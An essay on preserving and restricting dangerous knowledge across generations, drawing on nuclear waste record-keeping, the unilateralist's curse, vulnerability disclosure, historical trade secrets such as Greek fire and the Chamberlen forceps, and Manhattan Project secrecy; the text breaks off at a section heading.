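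Nuclear waste programmes plan to rely heavily on two kinds of record. *Developing a Key Information File for a Radioactive Waste Repository* (NEA, 2019) describes the first, a single short document in a standard format that explains to a general reader what the repository is and why it is there. It is public, and the more copies there are in town halls, libraries and foreign archives, the better. The second, which the NEA calls a Set of Essential Records, is for specialists. Archivists and engineers go through an enormous amount of paperwork and select the original records that someone would need to understand how the repository works and make an informed decision about it.

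Choosing which records to keep is the difficult part. If a programme keeps everything, the important drawing is hard to find among millions of invoices, but discarding records means guessing what a stranger will want to know in 500 years. The relay system has a similar problem because each generation edits the file when updating it.

Sebeok wanted a small commission to hold the facts, with a legend for everybody else. The NEA approach gives everybody the facts, in a short version and a long one, so that no single group can lose or distort all of them. It keeps his redundancy and part of his relay, but drops the atomic priesthood. Wide distribution also informs anyone who wants the material for a bad purpose. This adds little risk for a repository, because its location is already public and digging up heavy waste containers from several hundred metres down is a large and visible operation.

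The project ended in 2018, and its final report, NEA's *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory Across Generations* (2019), came out the following year. A successor, the Expert Group on Awareness Preservation, is now developing new approaches (NEA, 2025). The new name emphasises whether people are still aware of the site, which an archive alone cannot guarantee.

### Finland, Sweden and France

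Finland has gone furthest towards a working repository for spent fuel. Its repository, Onkalo, consists of tunnels more than 400 metres down in the bedrock of the island of Olkiluoto. The builder, Posiva, applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021 and began a trial run of the disposal process, without spent fuel, in 2024. Under Finnish law, responsibility for the waste passes to the state once the company has sealed the repository to the regulator's satisfaction. The state therefore also becomes responsible for preserving knowledge of the site, and it can use the land register to restrict digging there.

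Sweden uses a similar design. Its government approved a repository at Forsmark in January 2022, and construction started there three years later. Swedish work on memory has involved people from outside the nuclear industry. In 2019 the country's advisory council on nuclear waste ran a workshop in Stockholm with Linnaeus University and the national archives, and Hotzel presented the NEA's results there.

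France has the most practical experience because it already has a full repository. Its waste agency, Andra, closed a surface site for less active waste at La Manche, in Normandy, in the 1990s and plans to monitor it for about 300 years. Andra has printed the detailed records on long-lasting paper and keeps one set at the site and another in the national archives. There is a shorter summary for local officials and residents, and groups of local people meet to discuss how to keep the site remembered. In 2023 Andra applied to build Cigéo, a deep repository in eastern France for the most dangerous waste.

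Three decades of experience at La Manche show that an agency can organise archives and interest some neighbours, but they provide little evidence about whether this can continue into the site's third century, when nobody alive will have known anyone who worked there.

### Closing the door or keeping watch

All these programmes share the engineering principle that a repository should isolate its waste without human help. The NEA adds that the intention is still to watch the site and not abandon it. Custodians are an extra layer of protection, but the design's safety doesn't depend on them.

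Critics of permanent burial reject that order of priorities. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, among others, argues for "rolling stewardship", in which the waste stays monitored and retrievable, and each generation formally hands it over to the next with the knowledge and means to look after it. Rolling stewardship resembles the Nuclear Guardianship that Garfield favoured, with more emphasis on the handover.

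The best argument for monitored storage is that today's engineers may be wrong. The National Research Council warned that much of what scientists believed about the long-term behaviour of waste might prove mistaken. At the Hanford, Idaho and Nevada sites, contaminants had already moved through the ground in ways nobody expected. In a monitored store, people can repair a leaking container or treat the waste if chemists find a better method. Both are much harder in a sealed repository.

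But the same committee thought that institutions would fail too, and rolling stewardship depends on them entirely. If custodians hand over every 20 years, there will be 500 handovers in 10,000 years. If each has a 99 per cent chance of success, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them succeed is less than 1 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent each, it is only about 61 per cent. The chance of preserving the knowledge may be higher than this, because a later generation might recover what a failed handover lost, as the weapons laboratories did with Fogbank, although it would have to do so before the containers failed.

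Handling waste is also dangerous. In February 2014 a drum burst in the underground repository at Carlsbad because workers at Los Alamos had packed it with the wrong absorbent. The release contaminated the south end of the repository, and DOE stopped bringing in waste for nearly three years. Supporters of stewardship can fairly point out that staff were there to detect the release. But rolling stewardship would require people to repackage ageing waste repeatedly, and they could make this kind of mistake each time.

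Advocates of stewardship and repository designers disagree partly about timing, though less than their slogans suggest. American rules require that removing most of the waste remain possible for a reasonable period after disposal, although at Carlsbad the salt will slowly creep inwards and close around it. French law requires Cigéo to stay reversible for at least 100 years, so that several generations can change their minds before anyone seals it. Beyond that period, advocates of stewardship would keep the waste accessible for as long as it is dangerous, while repository designers want it out of reach before its guards lose interest.

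While permanent disposal is delayed, spent fuel remains under human stewardship by default. Most of the world's spent fuel is still in pools and casks at the surface, where its safety depends on staff who will all need replacing within a working lifetime.

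## When does restricting knowledge reduce the danger?

Custodians of nuclear waste have little reason to keep secrets, because most people would stay away from the site if they knew what was in it. Withholding needs a separate justification, and its supporters usually argue along these lines:

1. Some knowledge would allow a few people to harm a great many.
2. Some of the people who could learn it would use it that way.
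3. Once somebody has published it, nobody can take it back.
4. So the fewer people who hold it, the smaller the risk.

The first three claims are hard to deny for at least some knowledge. But the conclusion also depends on two assumptions that people tend to leave unstated: that outsiders won't get the knowledge some other way, and that they wouldn't have used it to protect themselves. Most disagreement about restriction is over these two assumptions.

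### If bombs were easy to make

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that case, Szilard would have begged his colleagues not to publish, but he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had then closed every physics department, some of the students forced to leave would have guessed the reason.

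Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

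He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the group whom no punishment would deter. At a rate of one in a million, if 1,000 people chosen at random share a secret, the chance that at least one of them belongs to this group is about 0.1 per cent. If a million people share it, the chance is about 63 per cent.

The hypothesis gives only limited support to custodianship. Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", because even a well-kept secret can be discovered again. He looks instead to much stronger policing and global governance, though he admits that both have serious potential downsides. In a world where bombs were easy to make, custodians would have very strong reasons to keep the method secret but would almost certainly fail.

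Still, a stopgap can be worth having. Some dangerous technologies may be hard to use at first, so that for several years only specialists in certain laboratories could misuse them. Screening those specialists would give everyone else time to prepare.

In a blog reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. He had not seen a data series showing that small groups can do more damage than before with guns, poison, germs or computer hacking. He also worried that very unlikely, extreme scenarios are a poor basis for policy. This objection is reasonable against preparing for unknown inventions, but weaker against guarding a particular method that experts already know is lethal.

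### Circles of experts

A more modest argument for restriction does not depend on a threat to civilisation. In *Some Information Is Too Dangerous to Be on the Internet* (2006), the philosopher Vincent Müller argued that if every use of a piece of information would be wrong, spreading it is wrong too. His example was a way to kill all life on Earth at once. He conceded that hardly any real information is like this, since even a poison would have a good use if it were the only way to remove Hitler from power.

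Müller therefore wanted to restrict dangerous techniques without erasing them, and keep the knowledge within "certain circles of experts". Somebody has to understand poisons and bombs to deal with them. The internet made this more urgent because it spreads finished techniques as well as facts. A phone company can tolerate a few specialists who know how to cheat a pay phone, but it has a serious problem once anyone can download a program that does it.

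In 2002 the German national railway had some success in suppressing two magazine articles on how to sabotage train lines. Google, AltaVista and Yahoo removed their links at its request, and the railway won two court cases in the Netherlands against internet providers that had refused to cooperate. This made the articles harder to find, though some copies may have remained.

Müller meant the restriction to be narrow. He would have let al-Qaeda run a website defending its views, as long as it contained no bomb-making instructions. He was much vaguer about the experts. He wrote that society must control how they use their knowledge, and that computer security specialists would make the most dangerous hackers, but he did not explain who would control them.

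### The unilateralist's curse

A secret becomes less safe as more experts share it, even if they are all honest and want what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They considered groups in which any member can act alone, the act affects everyone, and the members judge its value imperfectly. The act will then happen whenever the most optimistic member thinks it is a good idea, even if the others disagree.

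One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, although many people could have imported some. In 1859 a grazier called Thomas Austin decided that a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the model, an action has a true value V, and each of N people estimates it as V plus a random error. When V is negative, the action is a mistake. Let p be the chance that one person's error is large enough to make the action look worthwhile. If the errors are independent, the chance that all N people judge correctly is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

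1 − (1 − p)^N

If each holder of a dangerous method has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish, the chance of publication is 5 per cent with one holder, 40 per cent with ten and 92 per cent with fifty. To bring the risk with fifty holders down to 5 per cent, each would have to be about fifty times less likely to make the mistake.

When custodians appoint successors, N includes everyone who ever holds the secret. A committee of ten that replaces all its members every 20 years will have had fifty members after a century, so a risk that looked tolerable to the founders becomes nearly certain to materialize. More secrecy between members might help if it leaves few of them knowing enough to publish the whole method.

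In *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis asked whether the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, was a case of the unilateralist's curse.

### What voting changes

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. One way is to require a larger estimated benefit before acting. They calculated the threshold for a case in which both the true values and the errors in the estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person is able to act, that person should go ahead on any estimate above zero. With two people, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

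The group could also let one member decide. Their deliberately silly example is the tallest. This removes the curse because the group is then only as fallible as that member, but a majority vote usually does better. The table compares several rules for ten holders, assuming that each has a 5 per cent chance of thinking a dangerous release safe and the same chance of thinking a beneficial release dangerous.

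| Rule | Chance of a mistaken release | Chance of a mistaken refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member may release | 40% | Negligible |
| Any two members together may release | 9% | Negligible |
| One named member decides | 5% | 5% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 0.0003% | 0.006% |
| All ten must agree | Negligible | 40% |

Requiring unanimity reverses the unilateralist's curse. Any member can veto a release, so useful and harmless knowledge has a 40 per cent chance of being withheld. Bostrom and colleagues see the same problem in the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution.

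A voting rule only works if the losers cannot bypass it. An officer with one of two keys can't open a safe alone, but a scientist who has memorised a recipe can publish it even after losing the vote. When the secret is in people's heads, they are able to do what the first row of the table describes, and only loyalty or fear of punishment moves them to a safer row.

### When holders think alike

These figures also depend on members making errors independently, which is unlikely in a small body of experts. They have probably studied under the same people and read the same briefings, and under co-optation the existing members approved each new one. If all ten thought exactly alike, they would be right or wrong together, and both columns would read 5 per cent in every row. A shared outlook therefore makes a rogue release less likely but removes most of the benefit of voting.

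Even a moderate correlation between panel members' errors makes a unanimous mistake much more likely. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation of panels whose members are each right 70 per cent of the time. With fourteen independent members, the whole panel would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between the underlying errors, this rose to about once in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5 it rose to once in 66. Anyone who saw only the unanimous verdict could not tell that it was wrong.

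The model also assumes that everyone has the same aims. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with the same access presumably thought he should not leak them, but a commenter on the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* pointed out that many of them had taken part in what the papers exposed. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that leaking was a mistake. The members of any custodial body may have a similar stake in its secrets.

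That post argues that most unilateral action does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues partly agree, conceding that much of what people now call progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, adds that institutions often manage the problem already. For example, a chemist with a promising but possibly harmful drug molecule should usually pass it on, because later testing is designed to find the harm. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. Custodians mostly deal with such hazards, and publication has no later stage at which someone could stop it.

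### The case for openness

Restriction delays only those who have no other route to the knowledge. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for the release of powerful AI systems, but the reasoning applies more widely. Well-funded adversaries may be able to steal, buy or reproduce the knowledge, while a small organisation that needs it for defence often can't. In the model's baseline, adversaries take an average of about 1.05 years to find a substitute, and defenders about 1.43 years. After two years, 85 per cent of adversaries would have one, compared with 75 per cent of defenders, so restriction would be delaying a larger share of the people it was meant to protect than of their adversaries.

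Those rates are assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that openness is always better. Poorly resourced attackers have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so they would gain nearly the full benefit of a release. Restriction may be worthwhile because of them, even if it hardly slows a hostile government.

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can find mistakes. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) uses the formula for the unilateralist's curse to calculate the chance that at least one of N independent searchers finds the answer. By the same formula, if each reader has a 5 per cent chance of spotting an error in a safety calculation, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of fifty independent readers will spot it. Before the secret Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons. Bostrom recounts that they had wrongly assumed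 that one form of lithium would not contribute, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Outside physicists had no chance to check the prediction, though they might have missed the error too.

A visible attempt to hide something can also advertise it. Bostrom thinks this may have happened with bird flu research, where the argument over whether to publish certain results drew more attention to them than quiet publication would have. He also notes that the public would probably not know about a discovery that scientists had successfully suppressed, so the known cases make secrecy look worse than it is.

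### Software flaws

People who look for flaws in software have argued about these questions for years, and they can count the outcomes. A vulnerability is an error in a program that an attacker can exploit. Someone who finds one can keep it secret, tell only the program's maker, or publish it. Müller used vulnerabilities as an example of dangerous information, since hackers will exploit a published flaw. But if nobody reports a flaw, the maker cannot repair it, and users don't know they need protection.

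A common compromise is temporary custody, in which the finder of a security flaw tells the maker first and the public learns the details later. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) measures how long the maker knows and the public does not. It counts the days from when the flaw's number is reserved in the public catalogue, after the maker has accepted or confirmed the flaw, to when the flaw is published.

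Commey analyses a similar arrangement, in which selected defenders get a dangerous capability before everyone else. They gain a head start only if they finish installing their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the general release. At his baseline rate for adversaries finding a substitute, and with six months until general release, defenders who need three months on average have about a 74 per cent chance of finishing in time. If they need a year on average, the chance falls to 32 per cent. Custodians can therefore waste early access by giving it to defenders who are slow to act.

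How long a software flaw can safely stay secret depends on how soon somebody else will find it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) explains that reporting a flaw is worth more if attackers would otherwise have exploited it before another well-meaning person reported it. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found that 12.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities in their data had been discovered more than once. The rate ranged from 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for recent Android flaws.

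The research organisation RAND reported a lower figure. According to its press release, as quoted by the security company Flashpoint, the chance that two people find the same flaw is about 5.7 per cent a year, and flaws stay unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average after their first private discovery. RAND took this as a sign that disclosure may protect users only modestly.

But if the rate stayed constant at 5.7 per cent a year, somebody else would find about a third of secret flaws within 6.9 years and 95 per cent within 50 years. A rate that looks reassuring to an intelligence agency with a five-year plan would be far too high for custodians who need to keep secrets for generations.

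Both sets of figures are also about a decade old, and searching has become easier since. *SoK* (2026), a survey of vulnerability research with language models, found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. The number of records crediting an AI system with the discovery rose from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, still less than 3 per cent of the total. More discoveries do not prove that people are finding the same flaws more often, but it would be surprising if easier searching had no such effect.

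The value of publishing a program's flaws also depends on whether they are what Schneier calls "sparse" or "plentiful". Each repair leaves attackers with noticeably fewer ways in if the program has only a few flaws, but if it has thousands, they can use another one. In either case, temporary secrecy is easier to justify than permanent secrecy, because the maker can use the time to fix the flaw.

### Four conditions

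Software suits short custody because its flaws can be repaired and because other people keep finding them. Other hazards differ on both counts, and on two more that the arguments above have raised. Restriction is most likely to reduce the danger when a hazard meets four conditions:

1. Rediscovery is slow. A capable outsider who started today would need longer to find the knowledge than the danger will last, or at least longer than defenders need to prepare.
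2. Using the knowledge takes a scarce physical input, such as a material or machine that few people can get and inspectors can keep track of. Custodians can then guard the input even after the information has leaked.
3. Harm is easier than defence. If everybody learned the method tomorrow, attackers could use it sooner than others could protect themselves.
4. There are few legitimate users, so that restriction deprives few people of something they need and the number of holders stays small.

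The first two conditions determine whether restriction can work, and the other two whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Bostrom's bomb of glass and metal meets the third condition but fails the first two, so its custodians would soon lose control of it. Müller thought that the equipment and raw materials needed for real nuclear weapons, rather than a lack of information, had kept the number of owners low. If he was right, much of the protection that people credit to secrecy can come from a scarce input instead.

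A hazard may also stop meeting a condition it once met. Cheaper equipment can make a scarce input common, better search tools can speed up rediscovery, and a new vaccine can make defence easier than attack. Custodians who inherit a secret would therefore need to test it against all four conditions again, and be willing to publish it if the results have changed.

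## Did earlier societies keep techniques secret for generations?

Rulers, guilds and families have all kept techniques secret for generations. The longest-lasting well-known case is Greek fire, a burning liquid that Byzantine sailors sprayed at enemy ships through a tube called a siphon. *Secrecy, technology, and war* (Roland, 2017) dates its role in the empire's defence from 678 to 1204, a period of more than five centuries.

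### Greek fire

The chronicler Theophanes credited Greek fire to Kallinikos, a craftsman who fled from Syria to Constantinople in the 670s, while Arab forces were threatening the city. But according to an account from Southern Cross University, Theophanes also wrote that warships with siphons were available in 671–672, so Kallinikos may only have improved an existing weapon.

Modern interest in Greek fire has centred on the recipe. Haldon (2006), in *'Greek fire' revisited*, reported wide agreement that the liquid was based on petroleum and unrelated to gunpowder or other explosives. Scholars agree less about how the Byzantines delivered it, and one, Th. Korres, argues that they threw it by catapult. In 2002 Haldon tested a full-size siphon with crude oil and wood resin. It threw a flame about 15 metres, which shows that such a machine could work but not that the Byzantines built theirs the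 same way.

Besides the recipe, the weapon required a suitable ship, a way to heat and pressurize the liquid, a nozzle, and a trained crew. Even with modern welding, Haldon's team could not make a bronze tank hold the pressure safely, and had to move the pump. Byzantine technicians presumably found their own solutions to such problems, and a thief with only the list of ingredients would have had to find them again.

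### The emperor's excuse

In the tenth century, the Byzantine emperor Constantine VII compiled a manual of statecraft for his son, which included an answer to give foreigners who asked for Greek fire, as they often had. The son was to say that an angel had revealed it to Constantine the Great, the first Christian emperor, on condition that only Christians make it, and only in the capital. According to this answer, curses on the altar of Hagia Sophia threatened anyone who gave it away, even an emperor or patriarch, with loss of office and expulsion from the church, and God-fearing people were to kill the traitor. The son was also to describe a general who had taken a bribe and handed some over, and was consumed by fire from heaven as he was about to enter a church.

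Constantine VII offered this as one of several "prudent and clever excuses" for refusing greedy neighbours, although on its own it looks like the solemn rule of a custodial body. He used the same angel to explain why foreigners could not have the imperial crowns, and another of Constantine the Great's curses to explain why they could not marry into the imperial family. Constantine the Great had died more than 300 years before Kallinikos arrived. The story therefore resembles Sebeok's false trail, aimed at ambassadors, though it is impossible to know how many people at court believed it.

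Its threats were at least aimed at the holders of the secret, who were in a position to sell it, whereas the pharaohs' curses were meant for strangers. But a curse does little against a ruler who ignores it. Constantine VII's predecessor Romanos I had broken the marriage rule by marrying his granddaughter to a Bulgarian ruler. Constantine had to prepare his son for an awkward question about this, and suggested he answer that Romanos had been an ignorant commoner.

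### Was the knowledge divided?

Many historians think the Byzantines also protected the fire by dividing the knowledge, so that operators and technicians each understood only one component. The best evidence comes from two captures of the equipment. The Bulgars took 36 siphons and some of the liquid in 812–814, and the Arabs captured a fireship intact in 827. Neither is known to have used a siphon afterwards, although Arab armies threw burning naphtha, a light petroleum oil, in pots and grenades.

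This is suggestive, but no surviving document sets out the division of labour. The Bulgars may have understood the siphons but lacked oil, ships or trained crews. Some descriptions did get out. A ninth-century Latin manuscript names naphtha as the main ingredient and describes a furnace and a bronze tube, and a Byzantine princess, Anna Komnene, published what may be part of a recipe in the twelfth century. In 917, the king of Wuyue sent a similar oil to the Khitan ruler as a gift. Chinese sources record a piston-pumped flamethrower in 919, though its makers may or may not have known of the Byzantine one.

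Emperors also used Greek fire to defeat rebel fleets in 727 and 821–823, so keeping the secret in the capital protected whoever held the throne as well as the empire. Foreign navies eventually learned to defend themselves without knowing how the weapon worked, by staying out of range and covering their ships with hides soaked in vinegar.

No report confirms that anyone used Greek fire when crusaders attacked Constantinople in 1203 and 1204. The empire had let its forces run down, and it may also have lost access to the oil. It may already have lost the knowledge too. The first two problems could have led to the third, because a navy without oil or ships has no reason to train crews, and within a generation or two nobody knows how to use the weapon. Dividing the knowledge among groups of specialists would have increased this risk, since losing any one group would have disabled the whole weapon.

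### Murano's glassmakers

Venice tried to keep its glassmaking skills from spreading abroad. In 1291 it ordered the city's glass furnaces to move to the island of Murano, apparently because of the risk of fire, though the move also made glassmakers easier to supervise. The guild already had written rules, and within a few years the republic had forbidden guild members to leave and work elsewhere. The republic also rewarded glassmakers with unusually high status. If a nobleman married a master glassmaker's daughter, their children kept their noble rank.

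The most valuable secret was how to make *cristallo*, an exceptionally clear glass that Murano's workshops developed in the mid-fifteenth century. It required purified plant ash, carefully chosen quartz pebbles and considerable judgement at the furnace. Venice had little competition for roughly a century. But the ban on leaving kept masters scarce abroad, which raised the price foreign rulers would pay for one.

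By the second half of the sixteenth century, emigrants and the people they taught were making glass "in the Venetian style" in several countries. Giacomo Verzelini, a Venetian who had worked in Antwerp, obtained a royal monopoly in London in the 1570s. Glassmakers from Altare, near Genoa, spread similar skills openly because their guild sent members abroad as a business. In 1612 Antonio Neri, a Florentine priest, published a book of glass recipes, including one for *cristallo*.

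Rulers continued to recruit Venetians after the book appeared, which suggests that they did not think recipes were enough. In 1665 Louis XIV's minister Colbert brought Murano mirror-makers to Paris, where they were reluctant to teach their French colleagues. Two of them died there in 1667, and people suspected Venice of poisoning them. Nobody proved it, and stories about Venice's assassins are much easier to find than documented killings.

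Venice never formally gave up the secret of Murano glass, but the secret became less valuable as outsiders who could not copy the glass exactly found other products that customers wanted. English makers developed brilliant lead glass, Bohemians developed a hard crystal suited to engraving, and the French learned to cast large sheets for mirrors.

### The Chamberlen forceps

The Chamberlen family's secrecy about the obstetric forceps shows the harm of withholding a technique that posed no danger to society. The Chamberlens were medical practitioners in England, and their instrument had curved blades that gripped a baby's head, so they could deliver a living child when labour was obstructed. The usual alternative was to pull the child out with hooks, which generally meant it was dead or soon would be.

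The Chamberlen family kept the forceps secret for about a century, though medical writers disagree on how long. White, in *The Obstetrical Forceps*, dates the secret from the first half of the seventeenth century to the first half of the eighteenth. Donaldson (1912), in *Some Observations on the Use of Obstetrical Forceps*, says it lasted three or four generations. Greene, in *Forceps Delivery*, says it lasted only half a century, but that the instrument did not become generally known until about 1753. He may have been thinking of a Dutch secret published that year, a simple lever that practitioners in Amsterdam had supposedly bought from a Chamberlen.

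Unlike Greek fire, the forceps could have been copied by a competent metalworker after a glance, because the secret was mostly their shape. This may be why later stories have the Chamberlens carrying them in a huge locked box and blindfolding their patients. Those details are hard to verify, but the family certainly hid some of the instruments. Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* includes a letter about a find made in the early nineteenth century at a former Chamberlen house in Essex. A trap-door in an old closet led to a second closet, which held two bags of instruments and a petition to the House of Commons.

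In the petition, a Chamberlen lamented the deaths that ignorant midwives caused, claimed that he and his sons could deliver women without injury to mother or child, and hinted that he would reveal the method for money. He thus believed that people were dying because others did not know his method. Hugh Chamberlen also tried to sell it. Phillips recounts in *Men-Midwives of the past* that Chamberlen went to Paris in 1670 and tried to deliver a patient of François Mauriceau, the leading obstetrician of the day. She was very small and had rickets. The attempt ruptured her uterus and killed her, and Chamberlen soon left France. Two years later he published a translation of Mauriceau's textbook, with a preface criticising the use of hooks.

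Phillips thought the family would never be forgiven, but they had no obvious way to publish the design and still earn a living from it. Nobody knows how many lives earlier disclosure would have saved, since the first forceps were crude and probably harmed other patients besides Hugh's. But secrecy delayed improvements. Once other practitioners had the forceps, they lengthened the shaft and added a second curve to fit the mother's pelvis, which made the instrument much easier to use.

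The secrecy seems to have ended gradually. According to *The Principles and Practice of Obstetric Medicine*, a practitioner called Dusée had used and improved his own forceps before a description appeared in 1733, and another, Drinkwater, probably had a pair well before 1725. William Giffard's book came out in 1734, after his death. It is unclear whether these men copied the Chamberlens or came up with the idea independently, but some of them had kept it secret for a while.

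### Rebuilding the Ise shrine

Carpenters at Ise, in central Japan, have passed on a technique for longer than any of these groups, without needing to keep it secret. Ise is the most important shrine of Shinto, Japan's native religion. About every 20 years, builders rebuild its main wooden buildings on empty plots beside the old ones, and priests move the sacred objects across. The first rebuilding took place in 690 and the sixty-second in 2013. Preparations for the next, due in 2033, began in 2025.

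The interval between rebuildings is short enough that someone who starts as an apprentice at one can do skilled work at the next and supervise the one after that. The old building stands beside the new one until the move is complete, so the carpenters have a full-size model to check. Other artisans remake the textiles, swords and lacquerware. Some things at Ise are kept secret, and ordinary worshippers may not enter the innermost enclosure, but no one is harmed if another carpenter learns how to join the beams.

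The practice has failed once on a large scale. Civil war and poverty stopped the rebuilding of the main sanctuaries for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, long enough for everyone who had worked on the previous rebuilding to die. Work could resume because written records survived and because carpentry was an ordinary trade, with skilled people all over Japan. The Byzantines had no comparable group of outsiders who could build a siphon. Details of the buildings changed over time, and historians disagree about how closely today's shrine resembles the original.

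### Secrets that left no record

Historians can study a secret only if somebody eventually mentioned it. Perfectly kept secrets go unrecorded, like the suppressed discoveries that Bostrom mentioned, so custodians look less successful than they were. But historians also miss techniques that a group lost and then forgot it had ever had, which makes custodians look more successful. Nobody can work out how far these errors cancel, so nobody can calculate from the known cases how long a typical secret lasts.

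Ise has a similar problem, since people study it because it survived. A tenth-century Japanese legal code also required three other shrines, Sumiyoshi, Katori and Kashima, to be rebuilt every 20 years, but the regular rebuilding stopped long ago at all three. Even Ise's record is not good enough for nuclear waste. It had one long break in 61 intervals, a failure rate of about 1.6 per cent. At that rate, rolling stewardship would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of completing its 500 handovers without a break.

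The stakes were also much lower. None of these techniques could have destroyed a society, so their owners could tolerate some leaks, and their rivals had less reason to spend heavily on getting them. The Byzantines lost 36 siphons to the Bulgars and still had a useful weapon. Venice lost glassmakers to foreign courts for generations and remained rich. Custodians of something that could kill millions of people might not be able to tolerate a single leak, and there is no secret from before the twentieth century from which we can learn whether a group can meet that standard.

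## Did secrecy contain the knowledge of nuclear weapons?

The United States has tried to keep the design of nuclear weapons secret since before it built the first one. This effort is unusually well documented because officials had to preserve secret papers to guard them, and later released many of them. The historian Alex Wellerstein used those papers for his book *Restricted Data* (2021). He told D'Agostino (2021) that he chose not to seek a security clearance because he saw no value in knowing things he could not share.

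### Szilard's campaign for silence

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any government asked them to. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the first reactor, as saying that the physicist Leo Szilard was mostly responsible for the secrecy, and that neither generals nor security officers had started it.

In 1939 Szilard tried to persuade colleagues outside Nazi Germany to stop publishing on chain reactions. He had no way to enforce this, so one refusal was enough to defeat the plan, as in the unilateralist's curse. That spring a group in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie published its measurements anyway.

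He had more success in 1940. He held back a paper of his own in February, and other physicists withheld several more. The most important probably reported a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and the measurement showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would do this very well. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and abandoned graphite for heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it for their key experiments.

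This is the best evidence that voluntary silence achieved something, since a published American figure might have exposed the German mistake. But nobody could have planned for that mistake, and it may have had little effect. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, writes that Germany decided in about October 1941 not to mount a full-scale bomb project. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a study by Katja Grace that credits Szilard with limited or ambiguous success at best. Grace thought his efforts had made physicists more aware of what their research could lead to and had probably helped prepare the way for official censorship.

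### Inside the Manhattan Project

The army took charge of the bomb project in 1942 and brought its usual methods of vetting, fences and censorship. Its main rule was compartmentalisation, under which nobody learned more than their own job required. In *Loose Talk*, Shapin (2021) reports Wellerstein's guess that before Hiroshima perhaps 1 per cent of the project's employees knew its goal was an atomic weapon.

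Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, thought that restricting discussion between specialisms would hold up the work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, gave way after Oppenheimer told him that scientists had to talk freely across fields. Oppenheimer held regular meetings at Los Alamos where the leaders of the research divisions shared their problems. This openness also meant that a well-placed spy could learn a great deal, and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, was such a spy.

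Groves wanted to keep the knowledge from every other nation, including allies. He and his colleagues also kept it from most of Congress, partly because they feared that politicians would cancel the expensive project. As the work neared success, he counted seven congressmen who officially knew about it. Roosevelt didn't tell his vice-president, Harry Truman, who heard about the bomb only when he became president in April 1945. That July, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a terrible new weapon. Stalin seemed unimpressed, probably because he had already heard about it from Fuchs.

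### The Smyth Report

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the biggest secret, that an atomic bomb was possible. Within days the US government published an official history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, which sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. Smyth covered the administration of the project, the physics of chain reactions and the basic methods of making bomb material, but gave only a few facts about the weapon itself. Officials judged that everything in the book was common knowledge among specialists, bound to come out soon, or not essential to a country that wanted a bomb.

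Smyth's report set out what scientists could safely discuss, and it protected what it left out by concentrating on basic physics and high-level decisions. This drew attention away from the chemists, metallurgists and engineers. Officials prized their technical secrets most, as Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues explain in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (2023). Soviet scientists avidly read a translation of the report. Americans who had worked on the bomb were also avid readers, and many learned from it what colleagues in other specialities had been doing.

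### The plan to control material instead

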